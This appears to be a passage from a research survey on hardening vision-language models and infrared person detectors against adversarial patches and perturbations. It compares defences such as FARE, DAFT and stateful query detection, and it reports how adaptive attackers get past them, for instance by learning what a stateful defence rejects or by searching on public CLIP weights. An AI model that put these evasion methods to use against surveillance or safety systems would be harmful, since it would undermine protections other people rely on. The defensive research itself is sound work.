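Searching again helped the attack much less in a test on a person detector. Hu, Guo and colleagues report that UPPA, their reusable patch, succeeded on 86.21% of people without a defence, 66.09% after repair and 28.16% after adversarial training. A new search against the retrained detector raised the last figure to 36.89%. They retrained the detector on five attacked images for every clean one, whereas the UCGP defence changed only a small addition to the model. The more extensive retraining may have made the detector harder to fool, but the second search may also have been weaker.

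### One hardened encoder for several tasks

Many generative VLMs share CLIP's image encoder, so hardening that encoder once could protect all of them. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for captioning, question answering and classification. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, but this distorted the image vectors for other uses and worsened captions even on clean images.

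Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. It minimises

$$\mathcal L(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ the one in training and $z$ an altered version of image $x$ within the pixel limit $\epsilon$. At each step, gradients find the altered image whose vector lies farthest from the original clean vector, and training then pulls that vector back. The language model keeps receiving features close to those it learned to read, so it needs no retraining. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

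Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if two image vectors are a distance $d$ apart, their cosines with any text differ by at most $2d$ divided by the longer vector's length. In the example of the infrared person, "person" leads "dog" by 0.03, so the label stays the same if each cosine moves by less than 0.015. The bound guarantees this when the attack moves the image vector by less than 0.75% of its length. The guarantee is cautious, since most larger movements would not change the label either.

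The table compares FARE with two later methods from 2026, AdvFLYP and DAFT, and with a LLaVA model retrained around a hardened encoder. Each cell shows the score before and after hardening. Caption scores are CIDEr values, and the other scores are percentages. The studies use different encoders, images and attacks, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Task | Clean images | Pixel limit | Attacked images |
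|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Labels, 13 collections | 73.1 → 61.1 | 4 | 0.0 → 32.4 |
| FARE | LLaVA captions, COCO | 115.5 → 102.4 | 4 | 3.1 → 40.9 |
| FARE | LLaVA answers, VQAv2 | 74.5 → 68.3 | 4 | 0.0 → 30.5 |
| AdvFLYP | Labels, 14 collections | 62.0 → 55.8 | 1 | 0.05 → 37.7 |
| DAFT | Labels, 11 collections | 76.4 → 57.4 | 4 | 0.0 → 23.0 |
| DAFT | LLaVA captions, two collections | 102.4 → 80.8 | 4 | 3.1 → 32.7 |
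| DAFT | LLaVA answers, four collections | 55.3 → 47.5 | 4 | 0.4 → 24.5 |
| Retrained LLaVA | Captions, two collections | 100.3 → 92.1 | 8 | 1.1 → 43.5 |
| Retrained LLaVA | Answers, four collections | 54.5 → 49.4 | 8 | 0.0 → 30.2 |

Hardening one encoder clearly protects several tasks, but the model still does much worse under attack than on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on images built to fool OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP. LLaVA's caption score on these images was 25.5 with ordinary CLIP and 108.8 with FARE, so they no longer had a visible effect. When the attacker built new images against the hardened LLaVA, the score fell to 40.9. As with UCGP, the defence worked far better against existing images than against ones built for the hardened model.

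### Later methods

Two studies from 2025 extended this work. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaced fixed label templates with richer descriptions during training. *Robustness in Both Domains* found that FARE also works on larger CLIP encoders, and that a model resists attacks on both images and text only if both its encoders are hardened.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvFLYP, which finetunes CLIP on its original training task. It alters web images so that they no longer match their captions, then trains the encoder to match them again. Compared with AdvFLYP, FARE kept more accuracy on clean images (59.5%) but reached only 21.0% on attacked images. AdvFLYP's protection is narrow. It was trained with pixel changes limited to 1, and its accuracy was only 4.0% under attacks with a limit of 4.

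*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFT, which adds captions to FARE's approach. DAFT keeps the attacked image's vector near the original clean vector and closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. With a pixel limit of 2, it beat FARE by 1.2 points on labelling, 2.3 on captioning and 1.1 on question answering. It lost 0.6 to 1.9 points on clean images, so the net benefit is small.

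Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a larger change by retraining LLaVA to work with an encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked web images from the beginning. Under their strongest attack, the average caption score was 41.6 with this encoder and 13.0 with FARE. Further adversarial training of the connecting module and language model raised the 41.6 to 43.5. The same training failed on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, where the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the attacked score from 1.1 to zero. This suggests that a language model cannot learn to correct for an encoder whose features are easy to disturb.

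### What the CLIP defences leave untested

Schlarmann et al., Xing et al., Wang et al. and Malik et al. tested visible-light images with faint changes spread over the whole picture, not infrared images or patches. A patch can turn a white pixel black, a change of 255, while these methods trained with pixel changes limited to between 1 and 4. The methods may still help against UCGP, but their published accuracies don't predict how well.

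Most of the tests also used only gradient-based attacks. The standard version of AutoAttack, the usual test suite, ends with Square Attack, the gradient-free random search over coloured squares. Schlarmann and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, used only two of the suite's gradient-based parts. Xing and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so AdvFLYP may have been tested against a gradient-free search, though one limited to very faint changes.

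Defences may also reduce accuracy on clean infrared images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten land-use labels, FARE lowered CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. The average loss over all 13 datasets was 12 percentage points. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs can therefore badly damage recognition of images that look different, possibly including thermal images.

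Adapting a hardened encoder to infrared could also undo some of the hardening. When Malik and colleagues let the encoder's weights change during LLaVA's adversarial training, the caption score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. A useful test would be to adapt FARE's encoder to infrared with a low-rank update, measure its clean accuracy, and then run UCGP's search on it from scratch.

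Researchers have studied adversarial training for infrared detectors. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) argues that methods made for colour images ignore how infrared images form, and so protect infrared detectors too little. The same may apply to infrared VLMs.

### Agreement between outputs or sensors

Some defences change the image slightly each time the model processes it, without changing the model's weights. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The noise moved the features of attacked images much more than those of clean images. It also moved them back towards the clean features, raising the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes other defences that use this difference in response to noise.

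The noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies while building the adversarial image. The defence did not withstand attackers who fully adapted to it. Malik and colleagues call it a black-box defence because the attacker doesn't know the exact noise, although the attacker has the model's weights and gradients.

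Noise would probably be less effective against UCGP, because its search already averages over random noise and changes of angle and brightness. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Randomly rotating the image only slightly reduced the success of its attack, HardPatch, which places up to four patches on an image.

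Defences that act only when the model is in use preserve clean accuracy well. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP's average clean accuracy was 66.5% without a defence, 65.4% with the paper's own defence of this kind, and 54.4% after FARE. But the accuracy of TTE, another such defence, fell below 10% under attacks with a pixel limit of 4 and to nearly zero with a limit of 16.

The strength of the test attack matters as much here as in adversarial training. Xing and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR, an earlier fine-tuning method, with three attacks. It kept about 38% accuracy under two of them, including ordinary projected gradient descent, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. *FPT-Noise* (2025) uses an attack that raises CLIP's own classification loss and does not account for the defence. *ATAC* (2025) includes adaptive attacks and reports that some protection remains.

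A system with an ordinary and an infrared camera could also raise an alarm when its two models give different labels. The results for CFGPatch, the fractal patch for paired cameras, give a rough idea of how many attacks this would catch. On OpenAI CLIP, the patch fooled both models on 118 of 174 image pairs, only the infrared model on 29, and only the visible one on 3. The check would catch the 32 pairs on which only one model was fooled, plus any of the 118 on which the two wrong labels differed.

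LoSA, the recoloured logo, is harder to catch because it makes both models give the same wrong label. False alarms would be common with such models. In the CFGPatch test, at least one model was wrong on 126 of the 300 clean pairs, and whenever exactly one is wrong, the labels disagree and raise a false alarm.

### Limits on queries and scores

Query attacks send many similar images, so a service can look for them in a user's history. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting an attack from its sequence of queries instead of judging each image alone. QR-STT tries about 2,480 versions of one image for each target, which should stand out if they all come from one account.

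An attacker can also adapt to stateful defences. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng (2023) used the first queries to learn what the defence rejects, then chose later queries to avoid rejection. Attack success against recent defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of this weakness to the defences comparing queries one pair at a time.

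In a stateful defence, a stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on how many attacks such defences can detect. The trade-off is especially serious for surveillance, because consecutive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives CCTV stills as an example of harmless queries that may trigger an alarm. It also describes a method that flags accounts whose images often have two almost equally probable labels, although an attacker may be close to success by the time this pattern appears.

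A service can also return less information. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, returning only the top label meant that a targeted attack needed far more queries, but it didn't rule the attack out. HardPatch, for example, was designed for models that return only their final output.

A service can distort its scores if users need to see them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) adjusts the scores to misdirect an attacker's search without changing correct predictions. The method needs no retraining, and the tests include adaptive attacks. It would not affect UCGP, which searches using image vectors instead of scores.

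Withholding the image vectors would stop UCGP's search on the victim model. An attacker could still run the search on the public CLIP weights, where no service counts the queries, and try the finished patch on the infrared model.
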